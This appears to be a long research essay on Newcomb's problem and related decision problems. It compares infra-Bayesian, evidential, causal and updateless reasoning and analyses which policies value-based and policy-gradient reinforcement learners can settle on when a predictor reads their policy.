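A commenter on *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* suggested that the infra-Bayesian agent in Newcomb's problem is just an evidential decision theorist who gives probability zero to wrong predictions. A respondent agreed for Newcomb's problem but pointed to counterfactual mugging, where an evidential decision theorist refuses to pay after the coin lands heads but the infra-Bayesian agent pays.

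The reply works against an evidential agent that chooses after seeing the coin, but not against one that chooses a whole policy in advance, based on how well things are likely to go given that policy. If this second agent is certain that the prediction is correct, it evaluates each policy by its true expected loss. It therefore pays the mugger, refuses the blackmailer, and takes only the full box under the full-box query, where the infra-Bayesian model fails. In a single game with known rules, it always finds the true optimum, so the infra-Bayesian agent can never do better.

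The infra-Bayesian agent has an advantage when it doesn't know the rules. It can consider a perfect predictor as one hypothesis among many, including some that describe only part of the environment, and update on what it sees without abandoning the policy it would have chosen at the start.

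## Ratifiable policies and what learning agents settle on

Most learning programs estimate the reward for each action rather than comparing whole policies, and they choose the action with the highest estimate more and more often. This usually leads to the best policy in ordinary environments, but it can lead to the worst one when rewards depend on the policy itself.

### Ratifiable and optimal policies

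A policy is *ratifiable* if every action it chooses is best given that the policy is predicted. The idea comes from philosophers who distinguish a decision from the act that carries it out. For example, a decision to one-box is ratifiable only if one-boxing is still the best act given what that decision tells you about the boxes. Bell and colleagues treat the policy as the decision and the action drawn from it as the act, so they can define ratifiability without a theory of causation.

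A policy is ratifiable if every action it might take has the highest expected payoff when the prediction is held fixed. In a version of Newcomb's problem with payoffs of 5 and 10, if the policy one-boxes with probability p, one-boxing pays 10p on average and two-boxing always pays 5 more. Always two-boxing is therefore the only ratifiable policy. It is also the worst policy, because a policy's expected payoff is 5 + 5p, which is lowest when p = 0.

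In Death in Damascus, if you stay with probability d, staying is worth 10(1 − d) and fleeing is worth 10d. These are equal only at d = 0.5, so the even mix is the only ratifiable policy, and it is also optimal.

A decision problem can have several ratifiable policies. In the Coordination Game, you and a partner who draws from the same policy each choose A or B. You get 2 if you both choose A, 1 if you both choose B, and nothing otherwise.

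| | Ratifiable policies | Average payoff | Optimal policy | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | always two-box | 5 | always one-box | 10 |
| Death in Damascus | even mix | 5 | even mix | 5 |
| Coordination Game | always A | 2 | always A | 2 |
| | always B | 1 | | |
| | A with probability 1/3 | 0.67 | | |

Philosophers disagree about whether rational choices have to be ratifiable. Whichever side is right, ratifiability limits which policies a learning program can settle on.

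### Why a learner can only settle on a ratifiable policy

Bell and colleagues study learners that estimate the reward that follows each action in each state. These estimates are called Q-values. Their main theorem assumes that the learner becomes greedy, meaning that the probability that it takes an action with the highest Q-value tends to 1. It also assumes that the Q-values become accurate, meaning that if the learner's policy approaches some final policy, the Q-values approach the true average payoffs under that policy. Three standard update rules, Q-learning, SARSA and Expected SARSA, meet the second assumption if the environment is continuous, the learner tries every action infinitely often, and the learning rates are suitable.

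The argument is short:

1. Suppose the learner settles on a policy that isn't ratifiable. It then keeps taking some action a with positive probability, although another action b pays more under this policy.
2. The estimates approach the true payoffs, so b's estimate eventually stays ahead of a's by a fixed margin.
3. The learner becomes greedy, so its probability of taking a tends to zero, which contradicts step 1.

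For example, suppose a learner in Newcomb's problem one-boxes 90% of the time, two-boxes the rest, and changes its policy only after a long batch of rounds. In the first batch, one-boxing averages 9 and two-boxing 14, so the learner switches to two-boxing 90% of the time. In the second batch, one-boxing averages 1 and two-boxing 6, so it keeps that policy, even though its average reward has dropped from 9.5 to 5.5 per round. It doesn't switch back because it only compares actions within the same batch, and two-boxing averages 5 more than one-boxing in every batch.

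A learner that stops exploring faces a weaker condition. It can settle on a policy only if all the actions that policy takes have the same expected reward. Every policy that never randomises meets this condition, so a learner that stops exploring early enough could one-box forever.

Even the weaker condition can exclude the optimal policy. Bell and colleagues give an example with two actions, where x is the probability of taking the first. The second action's reward is −100(x − 1/2)², and the first action's reward is always 1 higher. Both rewards fall as the policy moves away from an even mix, so the best policy takes the first action with probability 0.505. No learner of this kind can settle on that policy, because it takes both actions even though the first has a higher reward.

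The same problem undermines the Bellman optimality equation, on which much of reinforcement learning relies. In this equation, the value of a state under the optimal policy equals what you would get by choosing the best action there and acting optimally afterwards. In Newcomb's problem, the optimal policy is worth 10, but two-boxing when the Being expects that policy pays 15. For a policy that one-boxes with probability p, the two sides of the equation are 5 + 5p and 5 + 10p. These are equal only at p = 0, so the only policy that satisfies the equation is to always two-box, which is the worst policy.

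### When no ratifiable policy exists

Bell and colleagues prove that every continuous environment has a ratifiable policy. Each policy π has a set of policies that use only the actions that are best when π is predicted, and π is ratifiable if it belongs to its own set. Each set is convex because any mixture of best actions is as good as any one of them, and continuity ensures that the map from policies to sets has a closed graph. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which is also used to prove that reflective oracles exist, then guarantees that some policy is ratifiable.

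Without continuity, a ratifiable policy may not exist. Suppose Death goes to Damascus if your probability d of staying there is at least one half, and to Aleppo otherwise. If d is at least one half, you should always flee, which would make d = 0. If d is less than one half, you should always stay, which would make d = 1. So no policy is ratifiable, although choosing each city with equal probability is still optimal.

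In *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal (2026) studies a repair in which the learner draws a whole policy at random before each episode and the environment responds to the policy drawn. If Death responds this way, you could toss a coin each morning to choose between staying in Damascus with probability 0.5 and staying with probability 0.499. Death goes to Damascus in the first case and Aleppo in the second, so you survive 49.95% of the time. If Death's movements stayed the same, always going to one city would raise that only to 50%, so you have almost nothing to gain by changing.

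Mandal proves that a learner can always approach a mixture that no small change would improve, however abruptly the environment responds. Improvements from larger changes are harder to rule out if the policy also affects transitions between states. A sustained change of behaviour might do better in states that the current policy seldom reaches, and Mandal constructs an environment where every mixture can be improved in this way. Mixtures don't make one-boxing ratifiable either, since two-boxing is still better by 5 in any round where the learner would have one-boxed.

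### Learners that never settle

Even when a ratifiable policy exists, a learner may be unable to reach it. An *ε-greedy* learner takes the action that looks best with probability 1 − ε and experiments otherwise, with ε usually shrinking over time. In Death in Damascus, it never mixes evenly between the two cities, so it can't settle on a policy. While it mostly stays in Damascus, Death waits there, so Aleppo looks better until the learner mostly flees, and then Damascus looks better again. Over the long run it might spend half its days in each city and still die on nearly all of them, because Death knows each day's probabilities.

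A *softmax* learner can mix actions because it chooses each one with probability proportional to exp(Q/T), where Q is the learner's estimate of the action's value and T is a temperature that falls over time. At high temperatures the learner chooses almost evenly among the actions, and at low temperatures it nearly always takes the one with the highest estimate.

To show that some softmax learners can't settle either, Bell and colleagues devised the Repellor Problem. It has three actions arranged in a circle, and action i pays on average

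πᵢ₊₁ + 8788 × πᵢ × (π₁ − 1/4)(π₂ − 1/4)(π₃ − 1/4),

where πᵢ is the probability of action i. The second term applies only if all three probabilities are at least a quarter. The only ratifiable policy is the even mix, which earns about 2.03.

Near the even mix, the second term is roughly 5.1 × πᵢ, so an action's reward rises with how often the learner takes it. If one action becomes slightly more likely than the others, the learner takes it even more often, and the policy moves away from the even mix. Once some probability falls below a quarter, the second term vanishes and each action's reward is just the probability of the next action in the circle. A learner that mostly takes action 2 then gets the highest reward from action 1. Once it mostly takes action 1, action 3 becomes best, and then action 2 again. No policy in this outer region earns more than 1/3.

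With probability 1, a softmax learner whose temperature falls to zero provably never converges here if it keeps exploring and uses the same learning rate for every action.

Failing to converge isn't always bad. Suppose an ε-greedy learner in Newcomb's problem tracks the average reward from each action over its whole history. It has one-boxed for so long that one-boxing averages close to 10, and its occasional two-boxing has also averaged about 10. When it experiments with two-boxing again, the box is full, so it gets 15, and two-boxing now has the higher average. The learner switches to two-boxing, but the Being reads the new policy and empties the box. The next two-boxing yields only 5, so its average falls back below that of one-boxing, and the learner returns to one-boxing.

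This learner one-boxes almost all the time without ever converging to one-boxing. Bell and colleagues' results on long-run frequencies allow this. If an ε-greedy learner's policy becomes deterministic apart from its switches, any actions it takes with positive long-run frequency must pay the same when each is always taken. Always one-boxing pays 10 and always two-boxing pays 5, so the learner can't divide its time between them in fixed proportions. It could also two-box almost all the time. If it starts out two-boxing, with estimates of 5 for two-boxing and 0 for one-boxing, its experiments give it no reason to change.

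### Slow cooling and loss-averse rock-paper-scissors

Bell and colleagues tested softmax learners in Asymmetric Death in Damascus, where dying in Aleppo still scores 5. The ratifiable policy, which is also optimal, goes to Aleppo with probability 2/3 and scores about 6.7 on average. They set the temperature in round n to n^(−α), so a larger α means faster cooling, and ran each learner for 5,000 rounds. They counted a run as converged if the learner's final estimate of the value of going to Aleppo was at least 5.5, which separates the mixed policy from always going to Aleppo, which scores 5.

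They ran 20,000 learners at each cooling rate, with α in steps of 0.025. The learners converged reliably when cooling was slow enough, but the curve had a kink at α = 0.5. To check that it wasn't an artefact, they ran 510,000 learners at each step of 0.005 between 0.5 and 0.55, and the kink remained.

Sampling error may explain the kink. A softmax learner goes to Aleppo twice as often as to Damascus when its estimate for Aleppo is higher by about 0.69 times the temperature. The random error in an average of n payoffs shrinks in proportion to n^(−0.5). If the temperature falls faster than that, the error becomes larger than this difference, and the learner can get stuck going to one city.

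The other experiment used rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who chooses each move with the same probability as the learner. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. Always playing the same move guarantees a draw, which is the best average score any policy can get. But this isn't ratifiable, because if the learner always plays rock, so does the opponent, and paper would win. The only ratifiable policy is to play each move with equal probability, which averages −3, the lowest score of any policy.

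In five runs of a softmax learner with temperature 1/log t, where t is the round, the probability of playing rock did not appear to settle. Five ε-greedy learners with ε fixed at 0.01 switched from one favourite move to another, keeping each for longer and longer. Bell and colleagues conjecture that slow-cooling softmax learners never converge in this game, but they could not prove it. The ε-greedy learners do better by cycling than they would by settling on the even mix, since they lose about 0.09 per round on average while they have one favourite move, compared with 3 at the even mix.

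### Which policy does the predictor read?

So far, the Being has read the learner's *current* action probabilities before each round. Policies in Bell and colleagues' model have no memory, so a learner is a program that moves from one policy to another, rather than being a policy itself. In the oracle model, the whole learning program counts as a single fixed policy, and reading the current probabilities means querying that policy on the history up to that round.

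The Being could instead predict the action itself. The reward then depends only on the action, and a learner that compares the two actions will one-box. *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory* (Oesterheld, 2018) shows that an agent that repeats what has worked well in the past follows evidential decision theory, which recommends one-boxing here. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reports an early experiment in which SARSA learners faced a version of Newcomb's problem where a robot decides whether to make repairs. They learned the action with the highest expected utility.

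The Being could also read the entire learning program before the first round. Suppose it works out the long-run fraction f of rounds in which the program will one-box, then fills the box in each round with probability f. One-boxing then pays 10f on average and two-boxing pays 10f + 5. The learner's choice in one round doesn't affect the box in the next, so a learner that keeps exploring settles on two-boxing, and the only correct prediction is f = 0. The ε-greedy learner no longer keeps returning to one-boxing, because switching to two-boxing doesn't empty the next box.

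A programmer who knows that the Being will read the program faces Newcomb's problem when choosing what to write. A program that always one-boxes earns 10 per round, and one that learns the value of each action ends up earning 5.

### Learning the value of whole policies

A learner could instead assign values to policies. Policy-gradient methods appear to do this, since they adjust the action probabilities directly to increase the average reward. But the usual formula assumes that the environment stays the same when the policy changes. In Newcomb's problem, it gives the benefit of raising p, the probability of one-boxing, as the payoff of one-boxing minus that of two-boxing, or −5, so the learner moves towards two-boxing. Including the effect of p on the contents of the box adds +10, which makes the true gradient +5.

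| | Usual gradient | Omitted term | True gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, raising p | −5 | +10 | +5 |
| Death in Damascus, raising d | 10 − 20d | 10 − 20d | 20 − 40d |

In Death in Damascus, the omitted term always has the same sign as the usual gradient, so omitting it slows the learner but doesn't send it in the wrong direction. The Tempting Button resembles Newcomb's problem in the sign of this term, which helps explain why two ordinary policy-gradient programs did badly there.

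Researchers in a newer field study the same distinction under other names. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls a policy *performatively stable* if it is optimal in the environment it brings about, and *performatively optimal* if it earns the most once the environment has responded. Stability is essentially ratifiability, and the paper gives a small example in which the optimal policy earns more than the stable one. The usual way to find a stable policy is repeated retraining, in which the learner finds the best policy for the current environment, deploys it, lets the environment respond and starts again. In Newcomb's problem, this leads to two-boxing after one step.

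*Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2025) adds the missing terms for the policy's effects on the rewards and on the chances of each next state. The paper compares this method with two stability-seeking ones in a simulated grid world, using 20 random seeds and 1,000 iterations. The new method reached an average return of about 18, or about 11 in a version that rewards randomness. One of the stability-seeking methods barely changed its behaviour between iterations and its return stayed near 0, while the other fluctuated more but made little progress.

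Their theoretical guarantee is much weaker than these results. It allows the final policy to fall short of the optimum by as much as the largest total reward any policy could collect. Using the method also requires knowing or estimating how the environment responds to small changes in the policy.

*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) does without such a model. Its learner deploys pairs of slightly different policies, measures what each earns after the environment has responded, and moves towards the better ones. In Newcomb's problem, it might find that one-boxing with probability 0.6 earns 8 and one-boxing with probability 0.4 earns 7. Dividing the difference in earnings by the difference in probability, 0.2, gives the true gradient of 5.

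They prove that this method gets as close as desired to the optimum in a reasonable number of trials if the environment responds smoothly, the learner visits every state often enough, and a bonus for randomness outweighs the environment's sensitivity to the policy. The method also did better than repeated retraining in their simulation. But the bonus changes which policy is optimal. In Newcomb's problem, a learner that gets a bonus of λ times the entropy of its choice (a standard measure of randomness) would one-box with probability 1/(1 + e^(−5/λ)), which is 99% for λ = 1 but only 73% for λ = 5.

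The agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* also scores whole policies from a finite list. It chose optimally in Newcomb's problem, both versions of Death in Damascus, and the Coordination Game, but it knew the rules in advance and so had nothing to learn.

Trying out policies works only if the predictor responds to each one. Suppose the Being has read the whole learning program in advance and fills the box with a fixed probability f. A learner that one-boxes for a thousand rounds earns an average of 10f per round, and if it then two-boxes for another thousand, it earns an average of 10f + 5. It therefore ranks two-boxing as the better policy, just as a learner that assigns values to individual actions would.

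| What the Being reads | Learner that values actions | Learner that values whole policies |
|---|---|---|
| The action in each round | one-boxes | one-boxes |
| The current probabilities in each round | two-boxes, if it settles | one-boxes |
| The learning program, once at the start | two-boxes | two-boxes |

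## Does the oracle model answer Newcomb's question?

Suppose you have to send a program to play Newcomb's game for you, and the Being will read its code before filling the box. Causal and evidential decision theorists agree that you should send one that one-boxes. They disagree about what to do if you are already standing in front of the boxes. The oracle model suggests an argument that the answer is the same:

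1. Newcomb's problem is a function from policies to payoffs.
2. The rational act is whatever the highest-paying policy prescribes.
3. One-boxing policies pay more than two-boxing policies.

So you should take only box 2.

The claim about payoffs is the least controversial of the three because it follows from the Being's rule when the boxes are closed. It can fail if the agent randomises and the Being either samples its policy or applies an exact threshold.

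### Two games in one story

Wolpert and Benford deny that Newcomb's story describes a single game. Write y for your choice and g for the prediction. Their joint probability can break down in two ways:

P(y, g) = P(g | y) × P(y), or P(y, g) = P(y | g) × P(g).

Wolpert and Benford give each version to an imaginary player. In the first, played by Fearful, you set P(y), the probabilities of your choices, and the Being sets P(g | y), how its prediction depends on your choice. If the Being makes its prediction match your choice, you should one-box. In the second, played by Realist, the Being sets P(g), the probabilities of its predictions, and you set P(y | g), which must be the same for both predictions because you don't know which one the Being made. You should then two-box.

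Fearful and Realist each reason correctly about a different game, but the two games' assumptions conflict. Realist assumes you can choose independently of the prediction, while Fearful assumes the prediction always matches your choice. If you two-box three quarters of the time whatever the prediction, it can't always match. The same conflict arises at almost any accuracy above one half. Wolpert and Benford conclude that Newcomb's question is "not properly posed" until someone specifies the game. They also calculate that, if you could pick the game, you should prefer Realist's if the Being would predict one-boxing there with a probability above 99.9%, and Fearful's otherwise.

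Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, replies that Realist's game leaves out the predictor's skill, since it makes the prediction independent of the choice. Two-boxers don't need to assume independence, because a causal decision theorist can accept that predictions and choices nearly always match and still two-box on the grounds that neither act can change what is in the opaque box. Neal is right, so specifying the game doesn't end the dispute.

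The oracle model stipulates that the Being's prediction depends on your policy, much as Fearful supposes. But in Bell and colleagues' definition, the reward still depends on both the policy and the act, and it becomes a function of the policy alone only if the policy also picks the act. A causal decision theorist can hold the policy fixed and vary the act. The infra-Bayesian definition has no payoff for someone who two-boxes with a one-boxing policy, so anyone who starts from that definition has already assumed what causal decision theorists dispute.

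In *Newcomb's Hidden Regress*, Maitzen and Wilson go further than Wolpert and Benford. They argue that the problem is ill-formed because its circumstances generate a regress. Whether or not they are right about Newcomb's story, the oracle model with closed boxes has no regress, because the agent's policy doesn't depend on the prediction.

### The best policy and the best act

Most causal decision theorists would reject the claim that you should do whatever the best policy prescribes. They accept that a one-boxing policy is a good thing to have when the Being reads it. But once the Being has filled the box, they think you should ask which act is best now, and that is to take both boxes. (Bell and colleagues' distinction between optimal and ratifiable policies separates these two questions.)

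One-boxers often ask why two-boxers aren't rich. Adam Elga's dialogue *Newcomb University* echoes the question with an expert on avoiding electric shocks who sticks his fingers into certain outlets. Only the experts get shocked, because children, animals and freshmen leave these outlets alone.

Causal decision theorists can reply that one-boxers end up richer because the Being offered them more. The two-boxer's box 2 is empty, so she can leave with $1,000 or nothing, and she takes the $1,000. The one-boxer's box 2 is full, so she can leave with $1,001,000 or $1,000,000, and she takes the smaller amount.

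*Functional Decision Theory* challenges the practice of holding the prediction fixed while varying the act. A working calculator shows 7336 when you add 6288 and 1048. If you imagine it showing 3159 while the sum stays the same, you are no longer imagining a working calculator. Similarly, if the act and the prediction both come from one decision procedure, you shouldn't imagine the act changing alone. A functional decision theorist who is 99% sure that box 2 is full still leaves the $1,000, because when she considers two-boxing, she imagines her procedure giving a different output, in which case the box would probably be empty.

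The same paper argues that each decision theory has its own notion of dominance, depending on what it holds fixed, so dominance can't be a neutral reason to two-box. It proposes comparing theories by how much utility they achieve, but this comparison isn't neutral either. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that writers often claim one theory outperforms another without defining performance. Sjölander suggests imagining a theory enforced across a whole population, perhaps through education, and measuring the average result.

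In Newcomb's problem, the result of teaching people to one-box would depend on when they were taught. If they learn before the Being examines them, they get $1,000,000 each. If they learn afterwards, they each get $1,000 less than they would have got by learning to two-box.

The best policy to choose in advance can also depend on how far in advance you choose it. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, consider a predictor that uses your genes. Committing to one-boxing after your birth can't affect the prediction, so a causal decision theorist would still choose a two-boxing policy. You would have to choose your own genes before birth for one-boxing to be the better policy. A comment on the essay *Can you control the past* describes a similar limit for causal agents that can replace their own decision theory. They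 would one-box only when the predictor examined them after the change, even if an earlier predictor could have foreseen the change.

In the oracle model, the policy is complete before the game starts, so evaluating policies means choosing as if nothing had happened yet. A defender of the argument has to explain why a person already in front of the boxes should choose this way. The calculator comparison is one explanation, but it works only if the act and the prediction come from the same procedure, which depends on how the Being makes its predictions.

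### What the oracle stands for

Neal describes a predictor that someone could build today. It sorts people into categories, such as philosophy graduate students, and predicts that you will do what most people in your category have done. With good data it could be accurate enough for evidential decision theory to recommend one-boxing, but Neal thinks you should two-box.

A simplified version shows why. The predictor now makes the same prediction for everyone. It fills every box if most people in the population would one-box, and otherwise leaves every box empty. You know that the majority is 80%, but you don't know which choice it favours. If you think both are equally likely and consider yourself typical, then your own one-boxing is evidence that most people one-box, with probability

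(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

One-boxing then has an expected payoff of $800,000 and two-boxing $201,000, so evidential decision theory seems to recommend one-boxing. But everyone finds the same thing in box 2, so every two-boxer leaves with $1,000 more than every one-boxer. The objection that two-boxers end up poorer therefore doesn't apply here.

This predictor doesn't respond to your policy. If only your policy were different, box 2 would contain the same amount, so two-boxing policies pay $1,000 more. The same is true of prediction by category, unless changing your policy would move you into another category. A good track record therefore doesn't justify using the oracle model unless the prediction would have been different if your policy had been.

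One-boxers may still resist this conclusion about categories. The philosopher John Pollock imagined that the predictor uses a gene, and that you can pay $500 to find out which variant you have. You would two-box whatever you learned, so Pollock thought you should save the $500 and two-box without the test. Ahmed replies that the test changes the problem, because your choice is evidence about what is in the box only before the test.

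A predictor could instead examine how you make decisions. Nate Soares suggests in *Notes on can you control the past* that it might only need to simulate your decision algorithm, which is a small part of you. Scott Aaronson argues in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) that a reliable predictor would need much more, because you could base your choice on anything, such as whether a childhood friend's name has an even number of letters. He therefore calls the prediction task "you-complete", meaning that the predictor would need a simulation detailed enough to be another copy of you.

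Soares's approach could work for someone who decides by following an argument. But an oracle has to be right about every policy, including one that depends on a friend's name, so it is closer to Aaronson's copy. Neal adds that the predictor would have to simulate your surroundings too, since you might choose differently if your pencil broke. Quantum mechanics rules out a perfect copy of a person, and nobody knows whether an imperfect one would be good enough. But a program in an artificial environment is easy to duplicate, and a faster computer could predict its choice perfectly. Neal considers this a different problem from the one Nozick posed for human beings.

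### If you might be the simulation

Suppose the Being predicts your choice by running a simulation of you that sees exactly what you will see. When you look at the two closed boxes, you could be either the person who will take the money home or the simulation.

If you are the simulation, one-boxing causes the Being to put $1,000,000 in the real box. If you are the real person, one-boxing costs you $1,000. If you think you are the simulation with probability c, one-boxing is better by

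c × $1,000,000 − (1 − c) × $1,000.

The expected gain from one-boxing is positive for any c above 1/1001. At c = 1/2 it is $499,500, the figure Cooper and colleagues give. A causal decision theorist can accept this calculation because no act in it influences the past. Dawn Drescher makes a similar point about transparent boxes, where even a small chance of being in a simulation could outweigh the extra $1,000.

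The causal agent with a reflective oracle two-boxed because it assumed it was the second call to its program. An agent that can't tell which call it is has to consider the effects of both.

The calculation assumes that the simulation receives the same inputs as you, since otherwise you could tell whether you were the simulation. It also assumes that you could be the simulation. Here Neal relies on functionalism, the view that a process that works like a mind has experiences like one. If the simulation had no experiences, you would know that you weren't it, and Neal would treat its prediction like prediction by category. Cooper and colleagues consider a looser view, on which you should identify with anything that will act exactly as you do, even if it isn't a simulation.

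The simulation must also care what the real person gets. If it doesn't, you should choose as if you were real, because if you are the simulation, your choice makes no difference to anything you want. A causal decision theorist would then two-box. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* concedes that this assumption may be a weak point. Neal finds it bizarre to suppose that a simulation that has your thoughts and can't tell it isn't you would be indifferent to you. Neal's earlier paper, *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, avoids the issue by supposing that you had always planned to give the money to charity.

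Someone could also object, as Neal allows, that this is no longer Newcomb's problem, because you can't be sure that the Being has already filled the box. Anyone who accepts this objection would have to exclude predictors that work by simulation, and Neal doubts that any other method could be almost perfect.

The argument extends to less accurate predictors. Cooper and colleagues describe one that tosses a coin. On tails it simulates you, and on heads it fills the box at random, so it is right 75% of the time. Philosophers disagree about how to count the possibilities when you may exist once or twice. One method gives you a 1/4 chance of being the simulation and another gives 1/3, but both are far above 1/1001.

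Several simulations complicate matters. Suppose the Being runs three and goes by the majority. You then have a 3/4 chance of being one of them, but your choice affects the box only if the other two disagree. If every version of you one-boxes with probability p, the advantage of one-boxing is

3/4 × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000 − 1/4 × $1,000.

This is zero at p = 0.9998, which is also the best policy against three samples. Neal shows that a causal reasoner has no incentive to move away from that policy. But two-boxing every time is also stable. If you are sure that all the other versions will two-box, you can't change the majority, so you may as well take both boxes. So uncertainty about who you are makes the best policy acceptable to a causal reasoner here, but it doesn't rule out a much worse one.

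Cooper and colleagues prove more generally that if the environment's response is a differentiable function of your policy, some assignment of credences about where you are in the problem always makes the best policy acceptable to a causal reasoner. These can include credence in being a predictor that isn't running any simulation. If the response can be discontinuous, some problems have no such assignment, at least if you must give some credence to being each exact copy of you that may exist and none to being in situations that never occur.

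The oracle model alone doesn't support the simulation argument, because an oracle can read one row of your policy without creating anyone who could wonder whether to one-box. To use the argument, you have to add the assumption that the oracle works by simulating you.

### Fair problems and the anti-Newcomb problem

If two-boxers lose because the Being rewards irrationality, the test may be unfair. Some tests are clearly unfair. For example, a commenter on Kosoy's post *Identity and quining in UDT* imagines a world where a proton beam destroys any computer that starts to run a particular decision algorithm.

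The beam would spare a second program that behaves identically but uses a different algorithm, but an environment that only queries the policy would treat both alike. Newcomb's problem is fair in this sense because the Being rewards anyone who would one-box, even out of superstition. Causal decision theorists can accept this and still two-box, since their argument doesn't depend on why the Being filled the box.

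Kosoy's *anti-Newcomb problem* shows that fairness in this sense doesn't protect a theory from being singled out. The Being predicts what an agent that follows updateless decision theory would do in your place, rather than what you will do, and fills box 2 if that agent would one-box. The updateless agent treats this as the usual problem and one-boxes, so box 2 is full for everyone. The updateless agent gets $1,000,000, while a causal agent takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000.

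The payoff depends only on what the agent does, so this is an ordinary environment and two-boxing is the best policy. But the updateless agent has a reason not to switch to two-boxing, because if its theory recommended that, the Being would have predicted it and the agent would get only $1,000.

The oracle model and updateless decision theory differ on what changes when you consider a different policy. In the oracle model, you change the player's policy and keep the Being's rule fixed. An updateless agent also changes the result of the Being's calculation, because the calculation runs the same decision theory. Both approaches lead to one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, where the Being reads the player's own policy, but they lead to different choices in the anti-Newcomb problem. You can therefore accept the argument from the oracle model without accepting updateless decision theory.

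Kosoy sides with the agent's builder, who can't change what updateless decision theory recommends and so does better to build an agent that two-boxes. Kosoy then supposes that the Being consults the *correct* decision theory, whatever that is, and expects this theory to recommend two-boxing. If it does, Box 2 is empty for everyone, and no agent can get more than $1,000. A commenter objected that a follower of the correct theory could get $1,000,000 by one-boxing. But a two-boxing rival would then get $1,001,000.

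Another of Kosoy's examples penalises anyone who does what the correct theory recommends. This environment also responds only to behaviour, but if the theory always gives a definite recommendation, its followers do worse than someone who ignores it. Kosoy proposes that the theory choose evenly at random, using bits that the Being can't predict, so that every player does equally well.

### What perfection adds

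If the prediction doesn't involve a simulation that you might be, replacing the oracle with a predictor that is right 99% of the time doesn't change what evidential or causal decision theory recommends. If the prediction does involve such a simulation, the case for one-boxing hardly changes either. A predictor that simulates you 98% of the time and otherwise fills the box at random is right 99% of the time, and you have about a 49% chance of being its simulation.

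Wolpert and Benford call perfect accuracy "a red herring". Ahmed argues in *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* that it is irrational to think infallibility makes a difference, and that people who think so are subject to a well-known cognitive illusion.

Some arguments need a perfect predictor. One of the simplest is that you should one-box because only two outcomes are possible, $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing. But if 10,000 people two-box against a predictor that is 99% accurate, about 100 of them leave with $1,001,000. A causal decision theorist can point to those people, whose payoff would be impossible with a perfect predictor. An imperfect predictor also changes the infra-Bayesian agent's calculation for closed boxes, because a wrong prediction is no longer a contradiction.

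An oracle also guarantees a correct prediction in your own case, whereas a success rate of 99% is only an average. The predictor could be right about all ordinary people and wrong about an unusual 1%, and you might have reason to think you are unusual. In Neal's example, the predictor, Cassandra, may predict philosophy students very well in general but do very poorly with a graduate student who used to be a military intelligence officer.

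The predictor's average accuracy can also be misleading if you know your own policy. Suppose half the players one-box with probability 0.8 and half with probability 0.2, and the predictor always knows which group a player belongs to. If it predicts each player's more likely choice, it is right 80% of the time, both for players who one-box and for players who two-box. But if you know you are in the first group, you know it predicted that you would one-box. That prediction is certain to be right if you one-box and wrong if you two-box. Your box is full either way, so you have no evidential reason to leave the $1,000.

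Accuracy can also be evidence about how the predictor works. Nozick thought that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time, though Neal expects that many people would still one-box. Neal advises two-boxing against a predictor that uses categories and is right 80% of the time, but one-boxing against one that is right 99.99% of the time, because that predictor is probably running a simulation. This is consistent with Ahmed's view, since the advice depends on the mechanism rather than on the difference between 99.99% and 100%. But accuracy can't be used to infer how an oracle works, because an oracle is perfect by definition and has no mechanism. A causal decision theorist who accepts Neal's argument therefore can't decide how many boxes to take without knowing what the oracle stands for.
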